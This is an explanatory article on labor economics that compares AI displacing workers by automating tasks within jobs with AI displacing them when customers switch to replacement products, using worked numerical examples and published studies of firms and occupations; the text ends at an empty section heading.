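# Whether AI displaces labor through task automation or by replacing whole products

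## Two ways a technology can cost people their jobs

Technological displacement is the loss of paid work when a new technology lowers demand for the people who do it. It can happen in two ways. An employer can use the technology to do part of an existing job, so that fewer people make the same product. Or customers can switch to a different product that meets the same need, which leaves less work for the people who make the old one, whatever tools they use. Artificial intelligence (AI) could displace workers in either way. Economists and commentators disagree about which will matter more, and the answer affects how much warning workers will get and which of them have reason to worry.

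Private tutoring could lose jobs in either way. A tutoring company might buy software that drafts its tutors' lesson notes. Each tutor would then spend less time on paperwork and could take on more pupils, so the company might need fewer tutors for the pupils it has. A person would still teach the lessons. Alternatively, pupils might start asking a chatbot their questions at home and cancel their lessons. The company would then have fewer lessons to teach and might need fewer tutors, even though it had automated none of their work.

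### Tasks, jobs and products

David Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Counting cash, answering a billing question and marking an essay are all tasks. A job is the collection of tasks that one worker does for an employer. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that an occupation combines jobs whose mix of tasks can differ. A radiologist's tasks include reading scans, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* lists several others: checking the findings against the patient's history, deciding how urgent they are, communicating the result and signing the report.

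A product is a good or service that meets a customer's need, such as an hour of tutoring, and an industry is the group of firms that sell similar products. A firm whose chatbot students use instead of a tutor probably belongs to the software industry, not education. In employment statistics, any jobs a new product creates can therefore appear in a different industry from the one that lost jobs.

Task automation and product replacement can both reduce the demand for workers. In task automation, a machine or program takes over tasks inside an existing job, while the product and the way of producing it stay broadly the same. In product replacement, customers switch to a different product that meets the same need, so demand falls for the old product and for everyone who makes it.

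The distinction between the two channels depends on how broadly "product" is defined. If pupils are thought of as buying "help with algebra", the chatbot could be described as automating the tutor's tasks, and the distinction would disappear. A workable test is what the customer has to do. The case is task automation if the pupil books the same lesson as before and doesn't see the change, and product replacement if the pupil has to stop buying one thing and start using another. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as self-checkout, where shoppers buy the same groceries from the same shop but do part of the cashier's work.

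### The employment identity

A piece of bookkeeping ties the two channels together:

employment = the sum, over all products, of (units sold × workers per unit)

In symbols, L = Σ qᵢaᵢ, where qᵢ is the number of units of product i that customers buy in a given period and aᵢ is the number of workers needed to supply one unit in that period. This equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing, but it helps distinguish the two channels. Task automation first changes the number of workers per unit, while product replacement first changes the number of units sold.

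Suppose a tutoring service employs 100 people and sells 1,000 lessons a week, or ten weekly lessons per worker.

| | Lessons sold per week | Workers per lesson | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Software cuts labor per lesson by 40% | 1,000 | 0.06 | 60 |
| Customers take 40% of their lessons elsewhere | 600 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Both together | 600 | 0.06 | 36 |

Forty jobs are gone in both the second and third rows, and only the sales figures distinguish the two cases. This is one reason why employment data alone are rarely enough to determine which channel was at work.

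The table shows only the first round of effects. After the automation in the second row, each lesson costs less to supply. If the company lowers its price and attracts more pupils, some of the forty jobs come back, and all of them do if sales rise by two-thirds, to about 1,667 lessons a week. After the switch in the third row, the chatbot also creates jobs, because somebody has to build and maintain it. Suppose its maker needs one worker for every 200 lessons' worth of use. Replacing the 400 lost lessons then creates two jobs, which are unlikely to go to former tutors, and total employment comes to 62. These figures are invented, and a replacement that needs a great deal of labor could add more jobs than it removes.

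### Where the channels part

In task automation, the employer decides whether to use a machine, largely on the basis of cost. Autor describes this as comparative advantage, in which a task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest economic cost, so people may well keep a task that a machine could do. His example is Nissan, which used industrial robots extensively to build cars in Japan and far more sparingly in India, where labor was much cheaper. The employer also has to be able to separate the task from the rest of the job without losing more than the machine saves. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* treats whether this can be done as the real question about AI and employment. Because the employer decides, it can also choose the pace, for instance by not replacing people who leave.

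Product replacement can eliminate jobs even when the employer hasn't chosen to automate. The tutoring company may have no interest in AI and still lose its pupils to it. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, gives the older example of nineteenth-century laundresses, who lost work when their clients bought washing machines and did the washing themselves.

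Competition between firms can blur the distinction between the two channels. If a rival tutoring company automates its paperwork, undercuts the first company and takes its pupils, the first company loses sales without having automated anything. This is still task automation, because the identity adds up products rather than firms. Across the two companies, pupils buy at least as many lessons as before, but each lesson takes less labor. Teddy Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, reports the worry that competition from "AI-first businesses" could speed up layoffs. Such businesses could displace labor through either channel, depending on whether they sell the same product at a lower price or sell a different product.

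The channels also reach different people. Suppose that the service's 100 employees are 75 tutors and 25 others who schedule lessons, answer the telephone and keep the books. If software takes over tutors' tasks alone and 40 jobs go, all 40 are tutors' jobs, and the other 25 people are safe. If 40% of the pupils leave and the company shrinks evenly, 30 tutors lose their jobs and so do 10 of the others. Those ten may do work that no program can do. Their trouble is that the work existed to support a product with fewer buyers. (Real firms do not shrink quite so evenly, since a company with 600 lessons a week may still want its one bookkeeper.)

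Seniority may not protect workers much either. *Winners and Losers* (Green, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) found that when an employer's competitors innovate, top workers are significantly more exposed than the average worker. The paper models this as creative destruction, growth in which new products and firms replace old ones. In the model, creative destruction concentrates the risk of loss on high earners and gives lower-paid workers a better chance of moving up.

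Firms that automate tasks can pass their labor savings on to customers as lower prices, which can offset some of the job losses. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note that cheaper production can raise employment when consumers respond by buying much more, either of the same product or of something else. This does not happen when customers want only a fixed amount. In a stylized case from Tawil, one employee oversees four checkout kiosks that have replaced four cashiers. Productivity rises, but automatic checkout does not lead shoppers to buy more groceries, so three jobs are lost.

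*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI systems compete with people for jobs and a firm's sales depend on its prices. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and dismiss a person when the saving on wages covers the cost of dismissal. In the model, cheaper AI displaces fewer people because it leads firms to expand, which keeps more people in work. People still lost jobs to AI at every price tested. When AI was much cheaper than people, dismissals made up about three-fifths of the loss and reduced hiring made up the rest. When the two cost nearly the same, dismissals stopped and the whole loss came from reduced hiring.

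This remedy works less well against product replacement. The tutoring company that has lost its pupils to a chatbot has not saved any labor, so it has to fund a price cut from wages or profits. The cut also has to be large enough to win back people who prefer the chatbot. If the chatbot is nearly free, the company cannot match its price and still cover a tutor's wage. The company can try to offer something the chatbot lacks, or it can automate, but automation reduces the labor in each lesson it still sells. The pupils' families keep the money they no longer spend on lessons, and what they buy with it supports jobs somewhere, though probably not many in tutoring.

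Task automation can also eliminate a whole occupation, so it is not necessarily the milder channel. According to the Conversable Economist blog, the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and the occupation then disappeared. People kept buying telephone calls, but automatic switching reduced the number of operators needed per call to almost none.

### The task view and its critics

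Economists have thought about technology and work mainly in terms of tasks since the early 2000s. They had found that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. They called this "skill-biased technical change", but the term didn't explain the pattern. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They argued that computers could do routine tasks, meaning those a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. Nobody could write such rules for nonroutine tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading people. They expected computers to make workers more productive at these tasks.

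To test this, Autor and colleagues matched job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue of what jobs involve, with census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, labor moved from routine to nonroutine tasks, especially in the industries that were computerizing fastest. They calculated that these shifts could explain 60% of the estimated increase in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which a count of job titles would have missed. This partly explains why the approach caught on.

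The study aimed to explain which skills employers wanted, not to forecast how many jobs would vanish. A footnote acknowledged that its focus on task shifts "within given jobs" overlooked two other ways technology changes work, namely new ways of organizing production and new products. In 2013, Autor cautioned against the temptation to forecast the future of work confidently from a very modest understanding.

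The framework has since expanded considerably. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) distinguish technologies that make labor more productive in its present tasks, that make capital more productive, that automate tasks, and that create new ones. All four concern how goods are made, so a customer's switch to a rival product has to enter the framework through demand. Research on AI has mostly focused on production. Most of the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed take a task-based view and assess only whether machines could technically substitute for labor, often by scoring how exposed each occupation's tasks are.

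Financial economists already study the two channels together. In *Measuring Creative Destruction*, Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026) separate displacement in the product market from displacement through the technologies a firm uses in production. Profits, revenue, employment and capital decline significantly at firms that score high on their combined measure of the two.

David Oks's essay *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (March 2026) brought the distinction to a wide audience through the history of bank tellers. Fortune (2026) called the essay influential. Oks attributes displacement to "paradigm replacement", which is broader than product replacement because it also includes a firm rebuilding its whole way of working around AI.

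On the task view, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes it, technology affects the demand for labor by changing the tasks within occupations, not by acting on occupations directly. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his co-authors Jin Li and Yanhui Wu add that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to go together, so AI can automate one task without automating the job. Oks argues that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" displaces workers, and he expects relatively little displacement as long as firms fit AI into jobs designed for people. In *How AI Will Erase Entire Industries Without Automating Them* (2026), the newsletter writer Alberto Romero extends Oks's argument from single occupations to whole industries. Frey thinks work will mainly move from paid professionals to their own customers, who will do it unpaid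 with AI's help. The people Tawil calls "the alarmed" expect both kinds of displacement at once, with AI doing some jobs from end to end while new AI-based competitors speed up the layoffs.

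## How automating tasks changes employment in existing jobs

When a machine takes over part of a job, the employer needs less labor for that part but may end up employing more people. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents a model that separates the forces that reduce employment from those that increase it.

Making any product takes a range of tasks. For a shirt, these include design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. The model places the tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, starting with those at which people have the least advantage over machines. Automation has reached a point I on this line. Machines can do the tasks below I, and only people can do the tasks above it.

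As with Nissan's robots, whether a machine gets a task it can do depends on cost. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti assign a task to machines when a dollar spent on machines gets at least as much of it done as a dollar spent on labor. For example, a clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour costs $3 per invoice, so a program would get the work if it cost $3 or less per invoice. Acemoglu and Restrepo simplify by assuming that machines are cheaper than labor for every task they can do.

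### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In the simplest case of the model, labor's share of an industry's income equals the length of its stretch of the line, N − I. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1, machines do the tasks up to 0.4, and the industry's income (strictly, its value added) is $100 million. Labor then receives 60% of that income, so the wage bill is $60 million. If new software moves I to 0.5, labor's share drops to 50%. This displacement effect, on its own, cuts the wage bill by $10 million.

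The software also cuts costs, so the industry can produce more, and it needs people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This productivity effect has to raise income by 20%, to $120 million, to restore the original wage bill. If income rises by only 5%, the wage bill ends up at $52.5 million.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, than about brilliant machines. So-so technologies are good enough to replace people but save little money. The saving also depends on wages, so the same machine may reduce the demand for labor where wages are low and workers are plentiful, and raise it where workers are scarce. Jones and Tonetti point out that if machines improve gradually, a firm automates a task when using a machine costs the same as using labor, so the switch itself brings no productivity gain. The gain comes later, as machines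 keep improving faster than people do. Displacement could then arrive well before the growth that is supposed to make up for it.

New tasks for people move N to the right. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the result the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the demand for labor. The line keeps its length, so the oldest tasks drop off the other end. In the example, moving N from 1 to 1.1 would restore labor's share to 60%. Computers took over some office tasks and created others, such as database design and computer security. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But the model treats workers as interchangeable, so it can't show whether the people who lost the old tasks got the new ones.

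Nobody observes tasks moving from people to machines across a whole economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it from changes in each industry's labor share. After accounting for changes in wages and capital costs, they count any remaining fall in the share as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement.

| Average effect per year, United States | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per head of population | 2.5% | 1.33% |
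| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the four decades after World War II, new tasks offset the labor displaced by automation almost exactly. After 1987, they offset only half of it, and productivity grew more slowly.

### What the model registers when customers switch products

Automation in one industry can also move spending to others, and the total wage bill then depends on the share of income those industries pay to labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the composition effect. In their example, labor's share of American farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread. Farming was then about a third of the economy. Total demand for labor still rose as activity moved from farms to industry, where labor's share was 47% in 1850 and rose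 to 55% by 1890.

This accounting could capture product replacement mainly through the composition effect, but only imperfectly. Suppose families move $10 million of spending from tutoring, where 70% goes to wages, to software, where 40% does. The composition effect is a loss of $3 million in wages. If the software industry also paid 70% to labor, the effect would be zero, even though the tutors would still be out of work. Similarly, activity in the United States kept moving from manufacturing to services after 1987, but the composition effect was small because the two sectors had similar labor shares.

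When families replace a tutor with a nearly free chatbot, they spend little of the money they save on software and most of it elsewhere, so the composition effect ends up comparing tutoring with restaurants or holidays. It also misses switches within an industry. The later data divide the private economy into 61 industries, and if buyers move to a less labor-intensive product in the same industry, that industry's labor share falls and the method counts the fall as automation. The composition effect also includes shifts in spending that come from trade or changing tastes. A small composition effect is therefore weak evidence that few people lost their jobs to product replacement.

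### How demand decides the outcome

Within a single industry, much depends on how customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Take the tutoring service again, with 100 employees and 1,000 lessons a week, and suppose that software cuts the labor in each lesson by 40%. Suppose also that labor is the only cost, that wages don't change, and that the price falls in step, to 0.6 of its old level. With a constant elasticity ε, sales grow by a factor of 0.6^(−ε). Jobs are sales times labor per lesson, so:

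jobs = 100 × 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 100 × 0.6^(1−ε)

| Elasticity of demand | Lessons sold per week | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 77 |
| 1 | 1,667 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 167 |

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total amount as before. All of it goes to labor, so employment doesn't change.

These assumptions favor job growth. If labor makes up only half the cost of a lesson, the price falls by 20% instead of 40%. With an elasticity of 2, there are then 94 jobs instead of 167, and keeping all 100 requires an elasticity of about 2.3. If a company keeps part of the saving as profit, the price also falls less, so demand grows less.

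The economist James Bessen has used this reasoning to explain the history of weaving. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, according to Bessen, in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, and the number of weaving jobs grew. One weaver could now do the work of fifty, so employment could grow only if people bought more than fifty times as much cloth. They did, because cloth had become so cheap. For the American cotton textile industry as a whole, Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand*, reports that labor productivity rose nearly 30-fold over the century while consumption rose 100-fold. (A larger and richer population presumably accounts for some of that.)

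The growth in cotton textile jobs didn't last. When cloth is expensive, people buy it for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price falls, they buy it for second sets and curtains, until they have about as much as they want. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and he found similar declines for steel and cars. Under the tutoring formula, 100 jobs would become 178 with an elasticity of 2.13 and 61 with an elasticity of 0.02. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s.

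Weaving is an imperfect test of automation. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012) attributes much of the growth in output per hour to better workers rather than inventions. Growing employment also did not protect the people who already wove by hand. In Britain, the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report. Their numbers held up for much longer, and they outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, according to figures from the MIT Stone Center (2026). Factory employment began to climb steeply only in the early 1820s, so power looms probably do not fully explain the collapse in pay. The number of handloom weavers did not reflect that collapse for more than a decade.

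Computers seem to have had some of the same effects. Bessen compared American occupations and found that employment grew 1.7% a year faster with average computer use than with no computer use. However, an occupation's employment tended to grow more slowly when others in its industry used computers. Typesetters, for instance, lost work to graphic designers who used computers. The net gain was 0.45% a year, though Bessen cautions that computers may not have caused it.

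His explanation of the weaving boom also relies on a demand model that assumes either that cloth has no close substitute or that the substitute's price hardly changes. An industry that faces a new AI product doesn't meet that condition. Its customers may have responded strongly to price cuts in the past, but that is a poor guide to what they will do once they can buy the AI product instead.

### Why partly automated jobs often survive

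Strong demand for a product creates jobs only if making it still takes people. It often does, because most jobs combine several tasks and a machine may do only some of them. The classic account of such work is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such production, a mistake at one step spoils the work done at the others, so the quality of each step multiplies the value of the rest.

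Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied Kremer's idea to AI, as Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the qualities multiplied together. If software takes over k of the tasks, the worker can spread the same hours over the remaining n − k and do each better. Imas calls this the "focus effect".

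Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker spends ten hours a week on each. Software takes over one and does it as well as the worker did, so the other three now get 13⅓ hours each. If the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities, output grows by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. It would grow as long as the software did its task at more than (3/4)³, or about 42%, of the worker's old quality. Real gains must be much smaller, since a radiologist who gets a third more time for each scan will not become a third more accurate. But some increase is plausible. The steps that still need a person limit what the firm can produce, which makes good work on them more valuable and may raise the wage.

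Jones and Tonetti apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" because the least productive tasks limit total output. In their simulation, automation speeds up economic growth, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In a scenario where people always do a small set of tasks, labor's share of income eventually rises to 100%. They warn that their numbers are very preliminary, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each sector had automated.

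The protection ends when the last human task is automated. Imas points out that firms have more reason to automate as they approach that point. Suppose that automating one task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm saves some of that person's time. If the task is the last one left, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that such jobs could become more and more valuable and then disappear almost overnight.

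Jobs with few tasks are close to that point from the start. Imas contrasts management consultants, who do research, analysis, presentations and client work, with long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive. Consultants may score higher on measures of AI exposure and still be safer. In some jobs with many tasks, the tasks are only loosely connected, so an employer can automate some without making the rest more valuable.

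Weak demand can also cancel the focus effect. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day but customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. Complementary tasks don't protect workers if people stop buying their product. For example, a tutor who is essential to a lesson still loses work if pupils stop taking lessons.

### Evidence from firms that adopted AI

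Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, looked for these forces in data on publicly traded US firms from 2010 to 2023, including about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings. They identified employees who built AI tools for their own firms and used a language model to extract from their résumés what each tool did. One JPMorgan employee's résumé, for example, described models that forecast risk and fraud in lending. They then compared these descriptions with about 20,000 task descriptions from a US government database. The closest match for the lending models was preparing reports on the risk of making a loan, a task of credit analysts.

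Firms shifted work away from tasks similar to those their AI tools perform. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, demand for the related skills in the firm's job postings fell by about 2% over five years.

The effect of automation on a whole occupation depends on how exposure to AI is spread across its tasks. Suppose two jobs each have four equally important tasks. In the first job, AI can do a quarter of every task. In the second, it can do all of one task and none of the other three. Average exposure is 25% in both, but workers in the second job can move the freed time to the three tasks AI can't do, while workers in the first compete with AI in every task. Hampole and colleagues give a customer service chatbot as an example of broad exposure and a program that files expense reports as an example of narrow exposure.

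One model predicts that demand for an occupation generally falls as its tasks become more exposed to AI on average, but rises when that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Average exposure lowers demand because AI replaces labor in each exposed task. AI also makes the occupation's output cheaper, so the firm uses more of it, but this doesn't make up for the lost labor if AI can replace labor within a task more easily than one occupation's output can replace another's.

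Simply comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would be misleading, because adopters tend to be large firms that grow slowly anyway. Hampole and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at which universities firms had recruited from between 2005 and 2009. State Street, a financial company in Boston, hired mostly from universities in New England, while its competitor BNY Mellon hired from those in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If a firm's usual universities later produced more AI specialists, adopting AI became cheaper for that firm, for reasons that had little to do with its prospects.

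In their preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's employment within a firm by about 14.5% over five years, relative to the firm's other occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's AI adoption also added 6.8 percentage points to its total employment growth over the same period. The estimates shrank somewhat but held up when the researchers left out the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most AI workers, and the high-tech industries.

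The forces largely canceled out, though not for every occupation. The table gives the estimated effects on five-year employment growth, in percent, relative to the average for all jobs. A plus sign under average exposure means the group was less exposed than most.

| Occupation group | Average exposure | Concentration | Employer's AI use | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
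| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

Food workers' share of employment fell the most of any group, even though AI barely affected their tasks. Their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than the firms that did. The direct effect of AI alone would have reduced the best-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7%, but after offsetting effects their share rose by about 3%.

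In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with patents and US census records and found the same pattern before AI. Over the twentieth century, average exposure reduced an occupation's employment, and the concentration of that exposure offset part of the loss. They also followed age groups over time and found that employment fell among workers already in exposed occupations, so the decline wasn't only due to young people choosing other careers. The benefit of concentrated exposure was especially large for the youngest of these workers, which suggests that older ones found it harder to move into the remaining tasks.

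Hampole and colleagues can't say whether AI raised or lowered employment overall, because their method only compares how occupations and firms fared against one another. Most of their data also predates generative AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses more recent payroll records, through June 2026, and finds no economy-wide displacement. However, it finds that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as employment of people their age in less exposed occupations.

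The 14.5% estimate captures almost none of the effect of product replacement because it compares occupations inside the same firm in the same year, which cancels out anything that shrinks the whole firm. If a company lost half its customers to a rival's AI product and cut every occupation by half, the estimate would show no effect. The model has a separate term for new products, but it covers those a firm sells itself, and the data can't separate their effect on the firm's growth from that of higher productivity.

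## How a better product takes work away from the makers of the old one

Product replacement begins with customers, so explaining it requires a model of how they choose between products. Kakhbod and colleagues use a standard model in which the elasticity of substitution between products is constant.

Customers in this model compare products by quality-adjusted price, which is price divided by quality. A $20 product and a $40 product that is twice as good are equally good value. The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how readily people switch between products. When one product's price falls by 1%, the quantity people buy of it rises by about θ% relative to the other products. The model assumes that θ is greater than 1, so a product that becomes better value also gets a larger share of spending.

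Suppose that product i has quality Qᵢ and price pᵢ, and call (Qᵢ/pᵢ)^(θ−1) its pull. Its share of the market's total spending is its own pull divided by the pull of all the products together:

share of i = (Qᵢ/pᵢ)^(θ−1) ÷ Σ (Q/p)^(θ−1)

Now a rival improves its product slightly and keeps the price the same. The rival's pull rises by θ − 1 times the percentage improvement. The total pull rises by less, in proportion to the rival's share of the market. The old maker's pull hasn't changed, so its share shrinks by the percentage that the total has grown. If total spending in the market is fixed, its revenue shrinks equally:

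percentage loss of revenue = (θ − 1) × rival's share × percentage gain in the rival's quality

If θ = 4 and a rival has 20% of the market, the old maker loses 3 × 0.2 × 1% = 0.6% of its revenue for each 1% gain in the rival's quality. If several rivals improve at once, the old maker's total loss is the sum of the losses from each.

A 1% price cut by the rival would have the same effect on the old maker's sales as a 1% gain in quality. Those sales therefore can't show whether the rival invented something better or automated its production of the same thing and undercut everyone else. Telling the two channels apart also requires information about the rival.

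### From lost sales to closure

The formula holds only for small changes. For a large change, suppose customers spend 100 in total, 80 on the old maker's product and 20 on the rival's. With θ = 4, doubling the rival's quality multiplies its pull by 2³ = 8, from 20 to 160, while the old maker's pull stays at 80. The old maker's share falls from 80% to 80/240, or about 33%.

Each firm in the model sets its price at a fixed markup over cost, so its gross profit is 1/θ of revenue, here a quarter. The old maker's gross profit falls from 20 to about 8. The model has no fixed costs, so the firm would shrink but stay in business. But suppose the firm also has fixed costs of 10, such as rent and product development, and that it starts with 100 employees and changes that number in proportion to its sales.

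| Rival's quality (1 = at the start) | Old maker's sales | Gross profit | Profit after fixed costs | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 67 | 16.8 | 6.8 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 13.6 | 3.6 | 68 |
| 1.75 | 43 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 53 |
| 2 | 33 | 8.3 | −1.7 | 0 |

The old maker stops covering its costs when the rival's quality has risen by about 82%. It still has half its sales and half its staff at that point, and the remaining 50 people all lose their jobs when it closes. If it had stayed open until the rival's quality doubled, it would still have received more than 40% of its customers' spending. A forecast that assumed jobs would fall in step with sales would have predicted that 42 people still worked there.

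Losses also speed up before the closure. The first 1% gain in the rival's quality costs the old maker 0.6% of its revenue, but once the rival has two-thirds of the market, another 1% gain costs it 2%. Someone who projected the early losses in a straight line would expect the firm to last much longer than it does.

Real closures are less abrupt than in this example. A firm that would owe rent even if it closed may keep operating until its lease ends, since a gross profit of 8 is better than nothing. It can move to cheaper premises, or sell its brand to a company that keeps some of the staff. The example also uses a model meant for markets with many small firms. A company with 80% of sales would probably have charged a higher markup at the start and had more room to cut its price later.

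In the example, however, a price cut can't save the firm. To match a doubling of the rival's quality, the firm would have to halve its price. Each unit costs three-quarters of the original price to make, so the firm would lose money on every sale.

Automation might save the old maker. Suppose labor is the only cost that varies with output, and software cuts the labor in each unit by 40%. If the old maker lowers its price by 40% too, it recovers to about 70% of the market, earns a gross profit of 17.5 and employs 87 people. Automating tasks then eliminates 13 jobs and preserves 87 that would otherwise have been lost. But if the rival makes the same saving, the old maker falls back to a third of the market and closes anyway.

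The result depends heavily on θ. When θ is 2, a rival that doubles its quality leaves the old maker with two-thirds of the market, but the old maker keeps 3% when θ is 8.

It also matters whether a better product brings new money into the market. Kakhbod and colleagues give a second version of the formula that drops the assumption of fixed spending. It replaces θ − 1 with

(θ − 1) − (ν − 1)(1 − m)

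where ν is the elasticity of substitution between this market and others, and m is this market's share of all spending. In a small market with ν = 2, customers respond to the better rival by moving money from other markets into this one. Total spending in the example then rises from 100 to 134, and the old maker sells 45 instead of 33. It survives, with 56 of its 100 jobs. When ν is below 1, improvement shrinks total spending, and the old maker does worse than in the table.

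### Displacement at American companies

Kakhbod and colleagues measured this kind of pressure on US public companies from 1997 to 2019 by comparing what each company did with what other companies were inventing. They used a language model to summarize the technologies described in each company's annual reports and in other companies' recent patents, then turned the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts describe similar things. A company scores high when many valuable patents at other companies resemble its own technologies.

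They compared companies within the same industry and adjusted for yearly conditions in each broad sector. The table shows how companies fared relative to otherwise similar ones whose exposure was one standard deviation lower.

| Difference in growth | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −11.2% | −30.8% |
| Gross profit | −10.6% | −29.0% |
| Employment | −7.5% | −23.9% |
| Physical capital | −14.6% | −44.1% |

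(These are differences in logarithms, which overstate large declines a little. The five-year employment figure corresponds to a fall of about 21%.)

Employment fell less than revenue in both columns, which suggests that firms losing sales keep some of their staff for a while. Workers may therefore get a little warning from falling sales.

These numbers describe a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, which is much larger than the difference between typical firms. Exposure varies mostly over time, and within a typical sector in a given year, the middle half of firms span only about 0.23 of a standard deviation. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range is associated with about 5.5% lower employment after five years, which is still a substantial loss.

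Kodak, the photography company, ranked at about the 81st percentile of exposure within the consumer goods sector in 1997–2000, the 83rd in 2005–2008 and the high 80s in 2009–2012, the period in which it went bankrupt. Procter & Gamble, which sells detergent and other household goods, ranked between roughly the 81st and the 90th percentile of the same sector in several of these periods but did not go bankrupt. A high score seems to indicate pressure from other firms' inventions, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a company will survive that pressure.

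The results don't prove that rivals' inventions caused the declines. Companies in stagnating markets also tend to have higher scores, and although the researchers controlled for the sales growth of each firm's closest peers, that may not remove the whole difference. But when they replaced each company's current exposure with its exposure five years earlier, most of the relationship disappeared. This supports their reading, because a permanent weakness in certain kinds of company would probably have shown up with the old scores too.

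In the paper's model, the "process channel", the counterpart to displacement in the product market, is nearly the reverse of task automation, though the two are easy to confuse. When other firms get better at a production method, they want more of the specialists who work with it, and no worker's tasks pass to a machine. The specialists' wages rise, and so do costs at every company that relies on them. For example, if rival steelmakers improved their electric furnaces, a company with the same kind of furnace would have to pay more for people who can run one.

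The measure is less clear-cut than the model. It shows only that a patent resembles a technology the company uses internally, and according to the paper, such inventions may "substitute for, automate, or render obsolete" the company's way of producing things. The measure could therefore include some task automation.

The data can't cleanly separate the two channels. The product and process scores have a correlation of 0.99, and of 0.82 after the researchers subtract the average for each sector and year. They overlap partly because both draw on the same annual reports. The researchers therefore combined them into one measure, which the figures above use. They also tested whether it mattered if a company's exposure leaned toward products or processes, and found no detectable difference for profit, revenue or employment. The study is good evidence that a company's employment falls when other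 firms invent things close to what it does, but it can't show how much of the fall comes from customers switching products.

The losses at exposed firms are also not net losses for the economy, since some of their sales and workers presumably went to competitors. Productivity did not grow faster afterward in more exposed industries, but the gap between their fastest- and slowest-growing firms, measured by revenue per employee, widened. Kakhbod and colleagues interpret this as activity moving from some firms to others.

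Their measure covers only inventions that listed companies patented, so it leaves out new business models, trade secrets and everything invented at private companies. A startup that took a listed company's customers with an unpatented chatbot would not have affected that company's score.

### Which workers bear the loss

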